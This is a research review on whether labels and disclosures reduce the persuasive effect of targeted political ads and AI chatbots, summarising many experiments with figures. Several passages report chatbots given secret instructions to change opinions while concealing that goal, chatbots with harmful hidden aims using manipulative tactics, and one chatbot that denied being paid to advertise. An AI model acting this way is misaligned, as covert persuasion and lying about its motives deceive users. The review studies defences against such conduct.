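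People can also lose out by avoiding targeted ads if the targeting was helping them find things they wanted. In a field experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) with 1,810 Facebook users who installed a browser extension, replacing microtargeted ads with untargeted ones sharply reduced clicks and long-run use of the platform. The researchers take this as evidence that targeting improves the match between people and ads. A click doesn't prove that an ad was good for the person who clicked, but some of the ads that people avoid after reading a notice would probably have been useful to them.

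## Do labels and warnings protect people from tailored political ads?

Lawmakers have proposed notices on political ads partly to protect voters, so researchers have looked beyond clicks and sales to whether people see the notices and whether those who do then distrust the campaign. One set of experiments also tested whether a warning cancels the advantage of matching an ad to the reader's personality.

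### Labels based on proposed laws

In *Effectiveness of Online Political Ad Disclosure Labels* (2021), Dobber, Kruikemeier and colleagues argued that legislators were writing rules for labels without evidence that the labels would work. They tested wording modeled on several proposals, including the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), then a draft, and the Honest Ads Act, a US bill. The 2,424 participants watched a video ad by the FNV, a Dutch trade union, about the minimum wage.

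Most of the labels disclosing sponsorship or targeting were large white letters on a black background, shown for ten seconds before, during or after the video. The DSA version had two screens. The first identified the sponsor, and on the second people read that the FNV was showing them the ad "on the basis of information about your income, age and gender". Another label had a dial running from "specific" to "broad", with the sentence "This advertisement is tailored to you personally".

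Most people did not notice most of these labels. Slight majorities noticed the DSA label, a similar two-screen label based on an Irish bill, and the dial. People who missed a label felt much the same about the ad and the union as people whose ad had no label. Those who noticed one understood the advertiser's goals better, but people who watch closely enough to notice a label may also be quicker to work out what a union wants.

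Other participants saw a traffic light that rated the ad's accuracy. People did notice the lights, and a red or orange one made the ad less credible. But the red light came with the sentence "This advertisement contains false information", which is a more obvious reason to doubt an ad than "Tailored to you personally". If the tailoring label were more colorful, people might notice it and still believe the ad just as much.

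*Shielding citizens?* (2024), a journal article by four of the five researchers, reports an experiment with 1,331 people. Labels based on the DSA and the Honest Ads Act increased persuasion knowledge, but there was only a slim chance that they would make the ad less effective or raise privacy concerns. The journal later printed a one-page correction, *Corrigendum to "Shielding citizens?"* (2025), so exact coefficients are best taken from the corrected version. Sponsorship labels similarly changed people's understanding more than their opinions.

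### Noticing a label and acting on it

In *Empty Transparency?*, Jansen and Krämer (2023) tested a targeting label days before Germany's 2021 federal election, placing it where Facebook normally prints "Sponsored". The 227 participants first stated whether they agreed with claims for and against climate regulation. They then saw a Facebook post that matched their view, from an invented politician in an invented party. The post had either no label, Facebook's usual sponsorship line, or the sentence "This content has been targeted at you based on your online behavior".

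Everyone had to look at the post for at least 30 seconds, but only 13 of the 76 people who saw the targeting label (17%) recalled it, and only 18 of the 75 who saw the sponsorship line (24%) recalled that. The targeting label made almost no difference to ratings. On a seven-point scale, the message's credibility averaged 4.23 with the label and 4.35 without one, and the politician's trustworthiness averaged 4.23 with the label and 4.21 without one. Persuasion knowledge didn't increase either.

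Jansen and Krämer calculated that their data were about 5 to 6.5 times as likely if the targeting label had no effect as if it had one. That is reasonable evidence that a label in small gray text on a Facebook post has no effect. It is much weaker evidence about how people respond when they know about the targeting, because so few participants knew.

In an earlier experiment by Kruikemeier and colleagues (2016), 122 people saw a party's message on Facebook. Among people who recalled the label, those who recognized the message as advertising tended to be less willing to share or discuss it, but they did not trust the party less. Adding an explanation of personalized advertising made no further difference.

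A more conspicuous notice reached more people but did not change their opinions. In *A Cue to Trust?*, Gordon, Stafford and Dommett (2024) showed 1,222 British adults four ads for an invented "Reconnect Party". They chose an unknown party because people with no opinion of an advertiser should rely more on other information, such as a label. For half of the participants, each ad had a bright yellow banner stating who had paid for it, how much they had spent, and that the party had selected the viewer by age, income and gender.

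Of the people who saw the banner, 44.5% recalled information about targeting, compared with 23.6% of those who saw no banner. The banner seems to have informed roughly one person in five. Both groups rated the party's trustworthiness at an average of 4.94 out of 7. People who saw the banner rated the ads as slightly more manipulative (3.42 against 3.33), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

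With so many participants, the average effect on trust is unlikely to be larger than about 0.1 points in either direction. But if the banner influenced only the one in five who learned about the targeting from it, their trust could have fallen by as much as 0.4 points without the experiment detecting it.

Gordon and colleagues also compared people who recalled the banner with people who didn't, and the result shows why such comparisons can mislead. People who didn't recall the sponsorship information rated the ads as 0.27 points *more* manipulative than people who did, the opposite of what we would expect if reading the banner had made people suspicious. The researchers suggest that some people may have answered that the ads hadn't told them who paid because they doubted that the party was being completely open. There was no such pattern for recall of the targeting information.

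People's opinion of the message was much more closely related to their trust in the party. Each additional point of agreement with the campaign, on a five-point scale, went with 0.76 points more trust. The researchers measured agreement after people saw the ads, so trusting the party may also have led people to agree with the campaign.

Voters may not need a label to recognize a political ad. In *More Than Meets the Eye*, Noetzel, Binder and Matthes (2024) tracked the eyes of 25 Austrians as they read Facebook posts from political parties, then replayed the recordings and asked them what they had been thinking. All 25 had recognized the posts as advertising, mainly from the slogans and tone, and had relied little on the "Sponsored" line. A label could instead reveal that an ad was targeted, but Noetzel and colleagues cite experiments in which people recognized that a party had targeted them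 and still responded favorably to it.

### Labels that reveal whose side an ad is on

Some labels change how people judge political ads. *Online political adverts* (Stafford, Gordon and colleagues, 2024) tested three real Facebook ads about sex education, shipbuilding and climate change, varying who appeared to have placed them. Each participant saw one ad with the Labour Party's name and logo, one with the Conservative Party's, and one from a group with no obvious party ties, such as the invented "Atmospheric Rescue".

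In the first experiment, 201 supporters of the two parties trusted an ad about one point more on a seven-point scale when it seemed to come from their own party rather than the other one. The researchers repeated the experiment with 404 people and found a smaller effect in the same direction. They describe the effect of the apparent source as about as large as that of the ad's topic.

People also rated ads from the unfamiliar groups more favorably than ads from the party they opposed. A party can therefore place an ad under a neutral name to reach opponents who would otherwise dismiss its message, which Stafford and colleagues call "clandestine campaigning". The shipbuilding ad was a real example, since the group behind it, Keep Britain Afloat, was linked to Labour through a trade union. Conservative supporters in the first experiment trusted this ad about as much under the group's name as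 under their own party's.

The researchers then tested whether imprints would solve the problem. British law now requires digital campaign material to carry an imprint, a line giving the promoter's name and address. The researchers showed 1,108 party supporters the same ads under the neutral group names, with imprints that named a party, an organization linked to a party, or only the neutral group. Whether the imprint named people's own party or the opposing one made no detectable difference. But people trusted ads more, and found them more interesting, when the imprint named only the neutral group than when it named the opposing party. These differences were small. Ads with neutral imprints also scored higher on trust than ads with imprints naming people's own party, which is hard to explain if people read imprints for partisan information.

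Unlike the targeting labels, the party logos were hard to miss and told readers something about the advertiser's interests. A notice that an ad draws on someone's age and income doesn't reveal whose interests the ad serves. In the voting game that van Gils and colleagues ran in Vienna, disclosing interests also changed people's trust. Still, lower trust in an opposing party's ad doesn't necessarily protect people. A Conservative who rejects a sound argument for building ships because it has a Labour logo has resisted persuasion without judging the argument any better.

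### A warning on ads that match the reader

None of these experiments compared a label's effect on tailored ads with its effect on untailored ads, so they can't show whether labels reduce the advantage of tailoring. The three experiments by Carrella and colleagues come closer to answering that question, and are the most direct test so far for messages that don't change in response to the reader.

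The researchers recruited people whose openness to experience was in the top or bottom 30%. A language model had scored each ad's text for its appeal to people high or low in openness. Each participant rated 15 ads, five that didn't match their personality and ten that did. Five of the ten matching ads, chosen at random, carried the warning pop-up. The ads looked like Facebook posts but had no images or advertiser names, so people had only the text to judge.

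Every participant rated all three kinds of ad, so people who rated everything highly couldn't distort the comparison. Carrella and colleagues chose this design after a 565-person pilot in which only one of two groups saw warnings. The warnings had no detectable effect, but the pilot had only about a 25% chance of detecting the effect the researchers were looking for.

They then ran the experiment with three samples, changing some details:

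- In the first sample (666 people), the pop-up included a short explanation of psychological microtargeting and its dangers.
- In the second (432 people), the researchers moved this explanation to the instructions and checked that participants understood them. Participants also read that a browser extension had compared each ad's text with their answers to an earlier personality questionnaire. After the sentence about a tailored style, the shorter pop-up continued, "If you encounter such content, it is likely a result of psychological microtargeting."
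- In the third (669 people), they repeated the second version with people who had never taken part in their microtargeting research.

For the second version, the researchers also removed government recommendations, such as advice about COVID-19, so that people wouldn't see a manipulation warning on sound scientific advice.

Participants rated each ad on several five-point items, including whether they liked it and whether they would click on it. The combined score therefore measures how persuasive they found the ad, not whether it changed their political opinions. The table shows how much matching raised this score and how much the pop-up lowered it. The share removed is the decrease from the pop-up divided by the increase from matching.

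| Sample | Advantage of matching ads | Drop with the pop-up (95% confidence interval) | Share of advantage removed | Advantage left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 666 people | 0.215 | 0.026 (−0.044 to 0.097) | 12% | 0.189 |
| 432 people | 0.149 | 0.033 (−0.039 to 0.106) | 22% | 0.116 |
| 669 people | 0.171 | 0.063 (0.001 to 0.126) | 37% | 0.108 |

Matching ads scored higher than non-matching ads in all three samples. The pop-up lowered the matching ads' scores slightly each time, but the drop was statistically significant only in the third sample, and only barely (p = 0.046). Carrella and colleagues report that matching ads remained significantly more persuasive even with the pop-up.

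### How much of the advantage might the pop-up have removed?

Carrella and colleagues conclude from equivalence tests that the pop-up had no meaningful effect. These tests check whether a confidence interval lies entirely within a range of effects that researchers consider too small to matter. They used their software's default range, which was one-tenth of the standard deviation of the ratings, or 0.126 points, in either direction. The 90% confidence intervals for the pop-up's effect fell inside this range in all three samples.

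That range is sensible for testing whether the pop-up changed ratings noticeably, but it is too wide for testing whether the pop-up protected people from targeting. Its limit of 0.126 points equals 59% of the advantage of targeting in the first sample, 85% in the second and 74% in the third. A pop-up that removed half of that advantage would have lowered ratings by only 0.07 to 0.11 points, which this test could classify as practically zero.

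The 90% confidence intervals do not rule out a reduction that large in every sample. Their upper ends are drops of 0.085, 0.094 and 0.115 points, or 40%, 63% and 67% of the estimated advantages.

The researchers' power calculations have the same limitation. They estimated that their three experiments had a 95% to 99.5% chance of detecting a 5% reduction in persuasiveness. That 5% was a share of the average rating for a matching ad, about 2.7 to 2.8, so it equals roughly 0.14 points, or 63% to 92% of the advantage. The experiments could therefore reliably detect the effect of a pop-up that removed nearly all of the advantage, but not one that removed a quarter of it.

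Combining the three samples gives a clearer picture. If the more precise estimates get more weight, the average drop is 0.043 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.003 to 0.082, and the average advantage is 0.176. The share removed is then

0.043 / 0.176 ≈ 24%.

If the advantage is exactly 0.176, the interval for the drop runs from 2% to 47% of the advantage. This calculation is rough because it treats the samples as independent, although their participants rated ads from the same collection, and because the size of the advantage is uncertain (0.09 to 0.26). It suggests that the warning probably had some effect, and that it left at least half of the advantage in place.

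Even a reduction of a quarter might not mean that the warnings protect people from targeting specifically, because Carrella and colleagues put no pop-ups on the ads that didn't match. If a pop-up would also have lowered ratings of those ads by 0.043 points, the matching ads' advantage would have been just as large when both kinds of ad carried a warning.

The advantage may also be larger than an advertiser would gain in practice, because the comparison ads were mismatched rather than neutral, as in the early studies of personality matching, and all participants scored relatively high or low in openness. A closer match also did not consistently make an ad more persuasive. Among the matching ads, people in the second sample gave higher ratings to those closest to their own openness, but there was no detectable difference in the other two samples.

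Finally, the experiments tested a warning on individual ads rather than a general warning. In the second and third samples, everyone read about microtargeting before rating any ads, and the researchers told them that the pop-up would appear on only some of the targeted ads. If these instructions made people more skeptical, ratings would have fallen for ads without pop-ups too. Alert participants could also have suspected that some of the ads without pop-ups were targeted. Either possibility would make the pop-up look less effective than it would be for someone who had never heard of microtargeting.

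### Why the pop-up did so little

Carrella and colleagues suggest that people may have taken the pop-up as a sign that the ad suited them, or may have been unable to disregard what they had already read. They also offer two explanations that concern personal data. The first is that participants may have found this use of their data acceptable. The instructions told them that the information came from surveys they had answered on the same platform. In the bookstore and art gallery experiments, people were less interested in the ad when told that the information came from another website or had been inferred. The same pop-up might therefore provoke a stronger reaction if a campaign had worked out someone's openness from their browsing. But that reaction would probably weaken all of the campaign's ads, whether or not they matched the person.

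The second explanation is that people find personalized content more acceptable than the collection of personal data it requires. Researchers call this the acceptability gap. Someone who enjoys relevant ads and thinks little about how companies produce them has no strong reason to act on a warning.

The pop-up may also have had effects that the ratings didn't capture. Carrella and colleagues suggest that it might make people less likely to share an ad, or more likely to support regulation of microtargeting. They also mention clicking, though one of their rating items already asked about it. People's ratings may not reflect their opinions either, as the virtual-reality experiment by Wei and colleagues suggested. A pop-up could make people less willing to change their minds without changing their ratings.

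The pop-up's wording may also have contributed. Participants read that the ad's *style* suited them, but not which trait it appealed to or which phrases did so. Someone high in openness who reads an ad about new ideas and distant places may just think it is a good ad. To correct for the match, they would have to know that they are unusually open, recognize that the ad appeals to open people, and estimate how much less they would have liked it without the match.

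### Teaching people to recognize a match

Lorenz-Spreen, Geers and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting people’s ability to detect microtargeted advertising*, tried to help people with the first two of these steps. Their participants were British women aged 18 to 40, and the ads were for beauty products, not politics. Five of the ten ads appealed to extraverts, with slogans such as "Love the spotlight", and five appealed to introverts, with slogans such as "Beauty isn't always about being on show". For each ad, participants answered "Do you think this ad is targeted at you?" Guessing would be right half the time.

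In the first experiment, with 284 women, one group filled in an eight-item questionnaire about extraversion. They then spent at least a minute on a screen showing whether they were extraverted or introverted and how they compared with 100 random people. The other group did the same for an unrelated trait, their inclination to engage with technology. The second experiment, with 544 women, left out the feedback. Some participants read a description of the trait and then filled in a questionnaire, and others only read the description.

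| What participants did before seeing the ads | Correct answers, extraversion | Correct answers, unrelated trait |
|---|---|---|
| Filled in a questionnaire and received feedback | 90% | 64% |
| Filled in a questionnaire without feedback | 83% | 67% |
| Only read a description of the trait | 72% | 70% |

A questionnaire that had people think about their own extraversion helped them, but a description of extraversion had no detectable benefit. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues conclude more generally that people may not understand how an advertiser could use their information to influence them, even when platforms such as Google and Facebook let them look it up. A notice that an ad targets extraverts seems to have a similar weakness if readers have never thought about whether they are extraverted. Some participants had this difficulty. For example, women who were only moderately extraverted did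 not benefit from the questionnaire unless they also received feedback.

The rise from 64% to 90% probably overstates how much better people would become at spotting targeted ads in daily life. The extraversion questionnaire determined which answers were correct, so participants who had just read "You are extraverted" also knew which ads would count as aimed at them. Some of the improvement may therefore come from agreeing with the questionnaire rather than from reading the ads more perceptively. That can't explain all of it, because the questionnaire improved accuracy by about 15 points even without feedback. Participants also knew from the instructions that the ads targeted different personality types, whereas someone scrolling through a feed would first have to suspect it.

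Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues measured whether people detected targeting, but not whether detecting it makes them harder to persuade. The pop-up experiments give some reason to doubt that it does much, since a pop-up that identified matching ads for people lowered ratings by only about 0.04 points. People who recognize a match on their own might react more strongly, because they can also see which part of the ad is aimed at them. Carrella and colleagues propose testing the pop-up and the training together.

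This kind of training also covers only one trait at a time. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues acknowledge that a useful tool would have to cover the most important traits that advertisers target. Even that would not prepare someone for an assistant that tailored its answer to a particular fact about their life, such as a worry about rent that it remembered.

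## Which disclosures make a chatbot less persuasive?

The pop-ups and labels on political ads did little to change how people responded. Notices attached to chatbot conversations have sometimes done much more, and in one experiment a notice removed nearly four-fifths of the chatbot's effect on people's beliefs. How well a notice works seems to depend on what it reveals. People usually respond much the same when told only that the speaker is an AI, but they often resist when told its goal or possible bias. None of these notices disclosed tailoring, so any loss of persuasion applied to the chatbot's messages in general, not specifically to their tailoring.

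### Learning that the speaker is an AI

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. Some participants read that an "expert AI model" had written it, some read that a human policy expert had, and some saw no label. The messages moved support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed this effect by only 0.11 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96).

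The label gave these readers new information. Without it, 39% thought a human had written the message and 31% thought an AI had, but 94.6% of those who saw the AI label believed it. They didn't treat an AI's argument as weaker. The word "expert" in the label may have helped the messages stay persuasive, and the researchers had corrected factual errors in them, so a label without that word on a less accurate message might have a larger effect. The experiment also reflects opinions of AI in 2024.

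Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found a similar result in conversation. GPT-4o argued with 955 people about a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief they held. Half were told they were talking to an AI, and the rest to an "expert". Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for other beliefs, and the drop didn't differ significantly between the two groups. Only 45% of the expert group clearly described their partner as human afterward, and 21% suspected an AI, but excluding the suspicious participants didn't change the result.

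In a newer experiment, by contrast, a chatbot was less persuasive when people knew it was an AI. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, recruited people with negative views of the COVID-19 vaccine and had Claude Sonnet 4 argue against a COVID-19 conspiracy theory that each of them believed. Confidence in the theory fell by 7 points among people who knew they were talking to an AI and by 13 among those who thought they were talking to a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. Participants also rated the supposed human as more neutral.

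Ballot and colleagues suggest that people care more about the source when the topic is their own health, and that opinions of AI may have worsened since the earlier study. But they excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, about a third of that group, and those who remained may have been easier to persuade in general.

Labels on images also seem to work better than labels on text. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labels on social media posts with AI-generated images lowered belief in the posts' main claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. This makes sense because a photograph is evidence only if a camera took it, whereas the strength of an argument for paying college athletes doesn't depend on who wrote it. An identity disclosure might therefore protect someone who would otherwise mistake a chatbot for a person or a fake photo for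 a real one, but it does little for people who opened an AI assistant themselves and already know what it is.

### Learning what the chatbot is trying to do

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr compared an identity disclosure with an intent disclosure in the same experiment. They assigned each of 1,500 British adults one of 60 policy proposals and measured support for it before and after a short chat with GPT-5.6 Terra. They took the design, the proposals and the chatbot's instructions from the large study by Hackenburg and colleagues, giving preference to proposals on which AI had already proved persuasive. They presented the chat as outreach from a campaign. The chatbot had no information about which disclosure a participant had seen, so it could not adapt to the disclosure.

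Support rose by 12.6 points without a notice and by 13.1 points with an AI label modeled on the European Union's transparency rules. After adjusting for people's initial attitudes, the difference was 0.06 points, and an equivalence test ruled out an effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction.

The third group saw the same label on a longer card. This card disclosed the chatbot's goal, position and instructions, including that it was not supposed to admit this goal and that it would use facts, evidence and expert opinions. Support in this group rose by only 6.3 points. The adjusted difference from the group that saw only the AI label was 6.83 points (95% confidence interval 4.40 to 9.26). About half of the chatbot's effect remained even though the card had disclosed its plan in advance.

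Some of those people may not have taken the card in. Although almost everyone in the label group remembered the AI label, only 79.1% of the third group remembered the intent disclosure. Another 1.4% of the label group remembered an intent disclosure they had never seen. If the disclosure affected only people who remembered it, its effect on them was

6.66 / (0.791 − 0.014) ≈ 8.6 points,

where 6.66 is the average effect in this analysis. The assumption may be wrong, because a notice can make someone wary at the time and still slip their mind by the end of a survey.

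#### How people resisted

The intent disclosure raised persuasion knowledge by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale compared with the AI label alone. People also reported more counterarguing (0.49 points) and found the conversation more manipulative (0.62 points). Anger did not rise detectably and stayed near the bottom of the scale. This pattern fits the forewarning account, in which people look for flaws in the message, better than it fits reactance.

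People answered the questions about counterarguing after they had given their final attitudes, so their answers can't show that counterarguing caused the resistance. The chats are better evidence because they took place before people gave those attitudes. In the intent group, 15.5% of people wrote an explicit objection such as "not convinced", compared with 7.5% in the label group.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no sign that the disclosure's effect on anger or counterarguing depended on how much people supported the policy beforehand. They did not report the same test for attitude change, so it is unclear whether the disclosure protects people equally well when a chatbot argues for something they already favor.

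The disclosure also made people consider the campaign's methods less acceptable (by 0.34 points on a seven-point scale) and made them more inclined to distrust the organization and hold it accountable (by 0.35 points). A campaign that could write its own disclosure would therefore have a reason to make it vague. The researchers argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

#### What the card leaves uncertain

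The card disclosed a goal, a method and an order to conceal the goal, and the experiment can't separate their effects. The order to conceal may have mattered a lot, since it makes the chatbot look dishonest before it writes anything. An ordinary assistant that had only drawn on a user's photos would have nothing comparable to disclose.

The conditions also favored the card, because it was hard to miss and participants saw it only once, so they had no chance to get used to it. But participants had to complete two rounds of conversation. Outside an experiment, some people would read the card and leave, which would protect them completely.

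### A general warning, or a warning on each reply

A much vaguer notice may work about as well. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, warned people that language models can have motives beyond accuracy, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present one side of an issue. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, this kind of warning reduced attitude change by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 59%). The first experiment used GPT-4.1 and covered housing policy, and the second used Grok 4.5 and covered 15 political questions.

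The average reduction was only 2.06 points on a 100-point scale, because the chatbots moved attitudes less on some issues than on others. The percentage may also understate the protection. The chatbots argued against each person's first answer unless it was near the middle of the scale, and people who give an extreme answer often give a milder one the second time, even if nobody has tried to persuade them. A warning can't remove that drift, which can be mistaken for persuasion.

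Some participants in the second experiment also learned which side the chatbot would argue for. The general warning reduced attitude change by 3.23 points, and the warning that included the chatbot's side reduced it by 3.50. The difference was far from significant, but the experiment could have missed a difference of up to about three points. Wood and Quinn's meta-analysis similarly found that naming the topic and position added little to a warning of persuasive intent. The stated position may therefore not have been the most important part of the British card.

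At the other extreme, a warning can flag manipulative replies as they appear. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 Americans seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as encouraging risky choices when someone asked about managing money. After the chatbot's third reply, about half of the participants saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, they saw a tag under each manipulative reply identifying the kind of pressure it used. They could click on the reply to see the manipulative wording highlighted, an explanation of the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve.

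With these disclosures, people's beliefs moved 3.3 points toward the chatbot's aim, 78% less than the 15.3 points they moved without them. People also trusted the chatbot's intentions much less (3.51 versus 5.02 on a seven-point scale). Their intention to act on its advice fell too, but by less than their ratings of its ethics and reliability.

Most participants did not question the chatbot's motives. They challenged its arguments or evidence in 28.4% of their messages and its intentions in only 4.6%, and they offered no resistance in 40.5%. Those who resisted less tended to move further in the direction the chatbot was pushing, but they may have resisted less because they found its advice more convincing.

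The system worked under conditions that a real manipulator would not allow, with the chatbot planning its tactic before writing each reply and the interface reading that plan. When the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two human annotators agreed only moderately with each other, and an AI classifier hardly agreed with them. Anyone trying to label tailoring from the outside would face the same difficulty, because an answer rarely shows which facts about the user shaped it.

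Training users may also help. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants role-played a language model going through training before they encountered a persuasive AI. This led to 42% lower odds of being persuaded, which would reduce a 50% chance to 37%, though the result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045).

### Learning that the chatbot leans toward the other party

A chatbot can also be less persuasive when people think it is politically biased. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) studied 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six economic misconceptions, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that every job an immigrant takes is one fewer for a citizen. GPT-4.1, instructed not to make up evidence, then tried to persuade each of them of the view most academic economists hold. Without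 a notice, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

Two of the groups first read a notice saying that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the party they opposed. One of these groups also learned about the politics of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Republicans read about his donations to Democrats and saw him with Nancy Pelosi, while Democrats read about his million-dollar gift to Donald Trump's inaugural fund and saw him with Trump. Agreement with the misconception fell by 0.93 points after the shorter notice and 0.86 after the longer one. These drops were 23% and 28% smaller than the drop without a notice.

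These notices were themselves tailored messages. The researchers used only true facts about Altman, but they chose the ones most likely to make each reader suspicious. Supporters of both parties came to think that the same chatbot, with the same instructions, was biased against them. The notices reduced its influence without revealing anything about how it produced its answers.

People who saw the longer notice wrote more in the conversation, and an AI judge that compared pairs of transcripts rated them more argumentative but not detectably more dismissive. Afterward, they were less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again and trusted chatbots slightly less. By contrast, Orchinik and Rand found no significant drop in general trust in AI after their warning.

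In the preprint *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), a fourth group read in a balanced notice that AI systems may be biased despite their designers' efforts and are "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth". The notice had almost no effect, reducing persuasion by an estimated 0.026 points out of 1.20.

### Fallibility and motive

The table shows the share of the chatbot's or message's effect that each notice removed. A negative number means people were more persuaded with the notice. Most figures use the researchers' adjusted estimates, so they can differ slightly from the raw averages. Several intervals are approximate because they leave out uncertainty about the effect without a notice.

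| What people learned | Experiment | Share of persuasion removed (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| An expert AI wrote the message | Gallegos and colleagues | −1% (−20% to 18%) |
| The speaker is an AI | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | 0% (−20% to 19%) |
| AI systems may be biased | DiGiuseppe and Robison | 2% (−12% to 17%) |
| The chatbot's training data favor the other party | DiGiuseppe and Robison | 23% (9% to 35%) |
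| The same, plus the politics of the company's head | DiGiuseppe and Robison | 28% (16% to 40%) |
| Language models can be prompted to persuade or manipulate | Orchinik and Rand | 46% (33% to 58%) |
| This chatbot has secret instructions to change your opinion | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | 54% (35% to 73%) |
| Which tactic and hidden aim lie behind each reply | Smith and colleagues | 79% (52% to 106%) |

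The experiments used different chatbots, topics and participants, so the order of the rows is not a reliable ranking. Still, the notices that worked gave people a reason to suspect the speaker's motives, while those that failed concerned what the speaker was or the mistakes it might make. The persuasion knowledge model would predict this pattern, which also fits the path model of sponsorship labels, in which people's attitudes changed when they understood that the content was meant to persuade them.

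Some of the apparent resistance may be people's reluctance to admit that the chatbot persuaded them. Most of these experiments relied on self-reported opinions, measured minutes later with no follow-up. In their housing experiment, Orchinik and Rand partly avoided relying on self-reports by having participants decide which of two charities should receive a $100 donation, but they combined this decision with four questions about attitudes.

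### Less persuasion and better judgment

A notice that makes people harder to persuade does not necessarily help them. Suppose that an AI moves people by *s* points in each conversation, toward the better-supported view in a share *p* of conversations and away from it in the rest. If a notice removes a share *d* of every shift, people move toward the better-supported view by an average of

*s*(1 − *d*)(2*p* − 1).

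If an AI shifts people's views by 10 points and is right 70% of the time, it moves them 4 points closer to the truth on average. A notice that halves every shift cuts this gain to 2 points. If the AI is right only 30% of the time, it moves people 4 points further from the truth on average, and the same notice cuts this to 2. A notice that weakens all arguments equally therefore helps only when the AI misleads people more often than it informs them. To improve people's judgment however often the AI is right, a notice would have to weaken misleading arguments more than sound ones.

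The bias notices had a clear drawback, because the chatbot was correcting misconceptions. Among people who had strongly agreed with a misconception, 34.4% of those who saw no notice abandoned it completely, compared with 22.1% of those who saw the longer notice. The people who argued more were defending mistaken beliefs, so their extra arguing was not a sign of better judgment. In an earlier study of news headlines, *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, readers were skeptical of labeled headlines even when they were true, which suggests a similar drawback.

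By contrast, every chatbot in the experiment by Smith and colleagues had a harmful aim, so almost any loss of influence was a benefit. They did not also test the tags on an honest assistant's replies, so we cannot tell whether people had learned to recognize manipulation or would have discounted any advice that came with warnings.

The British experiment is harder to judge. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's automated fact-check rated 95.7% of the chatbot's 12,681 factual claims as accurate, so the intent disclosure mostly weakened the effect of true information. But a chatbot told to win support for a policy can choose only the facts that favor it, and a reader who knows this has good reason to give those facts less weight. Whether halving their effect was too much or too little depends on what the chatbot left out, which people couldn't learn from the card.

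Orchinik and Rand note that their political questions had reasonable arguments on both sides, and they leave future research to test whether warnings also weaken accurate or socially useful persuasion. As with ads, researchers could pair the same notice with well-supported and misleading arguments. Adding a tailored and a generic version of each would show whether people were discounting the tailoring, the falsehoods or simply the AI. This would take eight groups, though, because each version would have to be tested with and without the notice.

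## What should we expect when an assistant says its answer used the user's profile?

No published experiment appears to have given an assistant a profile of each user, randomly shown some users the notice "this answer was personalized", and measured whether the answer influenced them less. The closest tests used ads. Carrella and colleagues put pop-ups on ads that matched people's personalities, and Matz and colleagues told some readers that an AI had tailored iPhone ads to different personalities. Four chatbot studies are also relevant. In one, users were told about hidden sensing, in another, personalized ads were labeled, and in the other two, the chatbot openly mentioned facts about the user. Any prediction about the effect of a profile notice has to be inferred from results like these.

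### Announcing hidden sensing

Of the four studies, only the one by Wei and colleagues compared an adaptive chatbot with an ordinary one both before and after a disclosure. Before the disclosure about heart rate and pupil size, participants rated the ordinary chatbot's persuasiveness at 2.33 out of 7 and the adaptive one's at 3.75. Judging from the averages for the last two conversations, the ratings then fell to about 1.88 and 2.21. The ordinary chatbot's rating dropped by about half a point and the adaptive one's by about a point and a half, so the disclosure seems to have made both less persuasive and given some added protection against tailoring.

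Gradual fatigue does not explain the drop well. Average ratings rose from 2.84 in the first conversation to 3.24 in the second, fell to 1.96 right after the announcement, and were 2.12 at the end. Because the announcement always came halfway through, something else at that point, such as the experimenter's interruption, could have contributed. The later ratings were also close to the bottom of the scale, which left less room for a gap between the chatbots.

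People's attitudes didn't follow their ratings. Their attitudes moved toward the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the adaptive version and 12 of 46 with the ordinary one. The study was small and found no clear change in the adaptive version's advantage after the announcement (p = 0.20).

Heart rate and pupil data are also imperfect stand-ins for a profile, because people can't choose what these signals reveal, whereas they typed most of what an assistant remembers about them. An assistant can also have data without using it. In a pilot, judges saw signs that the chatbot was adapting to emotion in 99.6% of comparisons when it had both the signals and instructions to use them, but in only 2.8% when it had the signals alone. A notice that an assistant "can access" a profile might therefore appear on an answer that the profile hardly changed.

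### A label on personalized ads

In an early experiment, *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested a label inside a chatbot. The chatbot inferred users' demographics, interests and personality from their messages and worked relevant products into its answers. The 179 American participants used versions based on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, both now old models. Some saw no ads, some saw unlabeled ads, and some saw a small "Sponsored" link below each answer that contained an ad. Clicking the link opened an explanation of the ad and the profile the chatbot had built.

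At least two-thirds of people in each group shown ads noticed products or brands, but fewer recognized them as advertising. Some thought the links were references. About half of the people shown the label missed it, and only three or four clicked on it. Almost everyone who noticed the label therefore learned that there was a sponsor but didn't see the profile. One person who opened the profile found it creepy, even though it contained some mistakes.

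More participants, about 18, asked the chatbot itself about the ads, and many told it to leave the ads out. One complained that the chatbot had denied being paid to advertise. Users may look for an explanation in the conversation rather than in a link beside it, so a false answer from the chatbot could undo the effect of an accurate notice.

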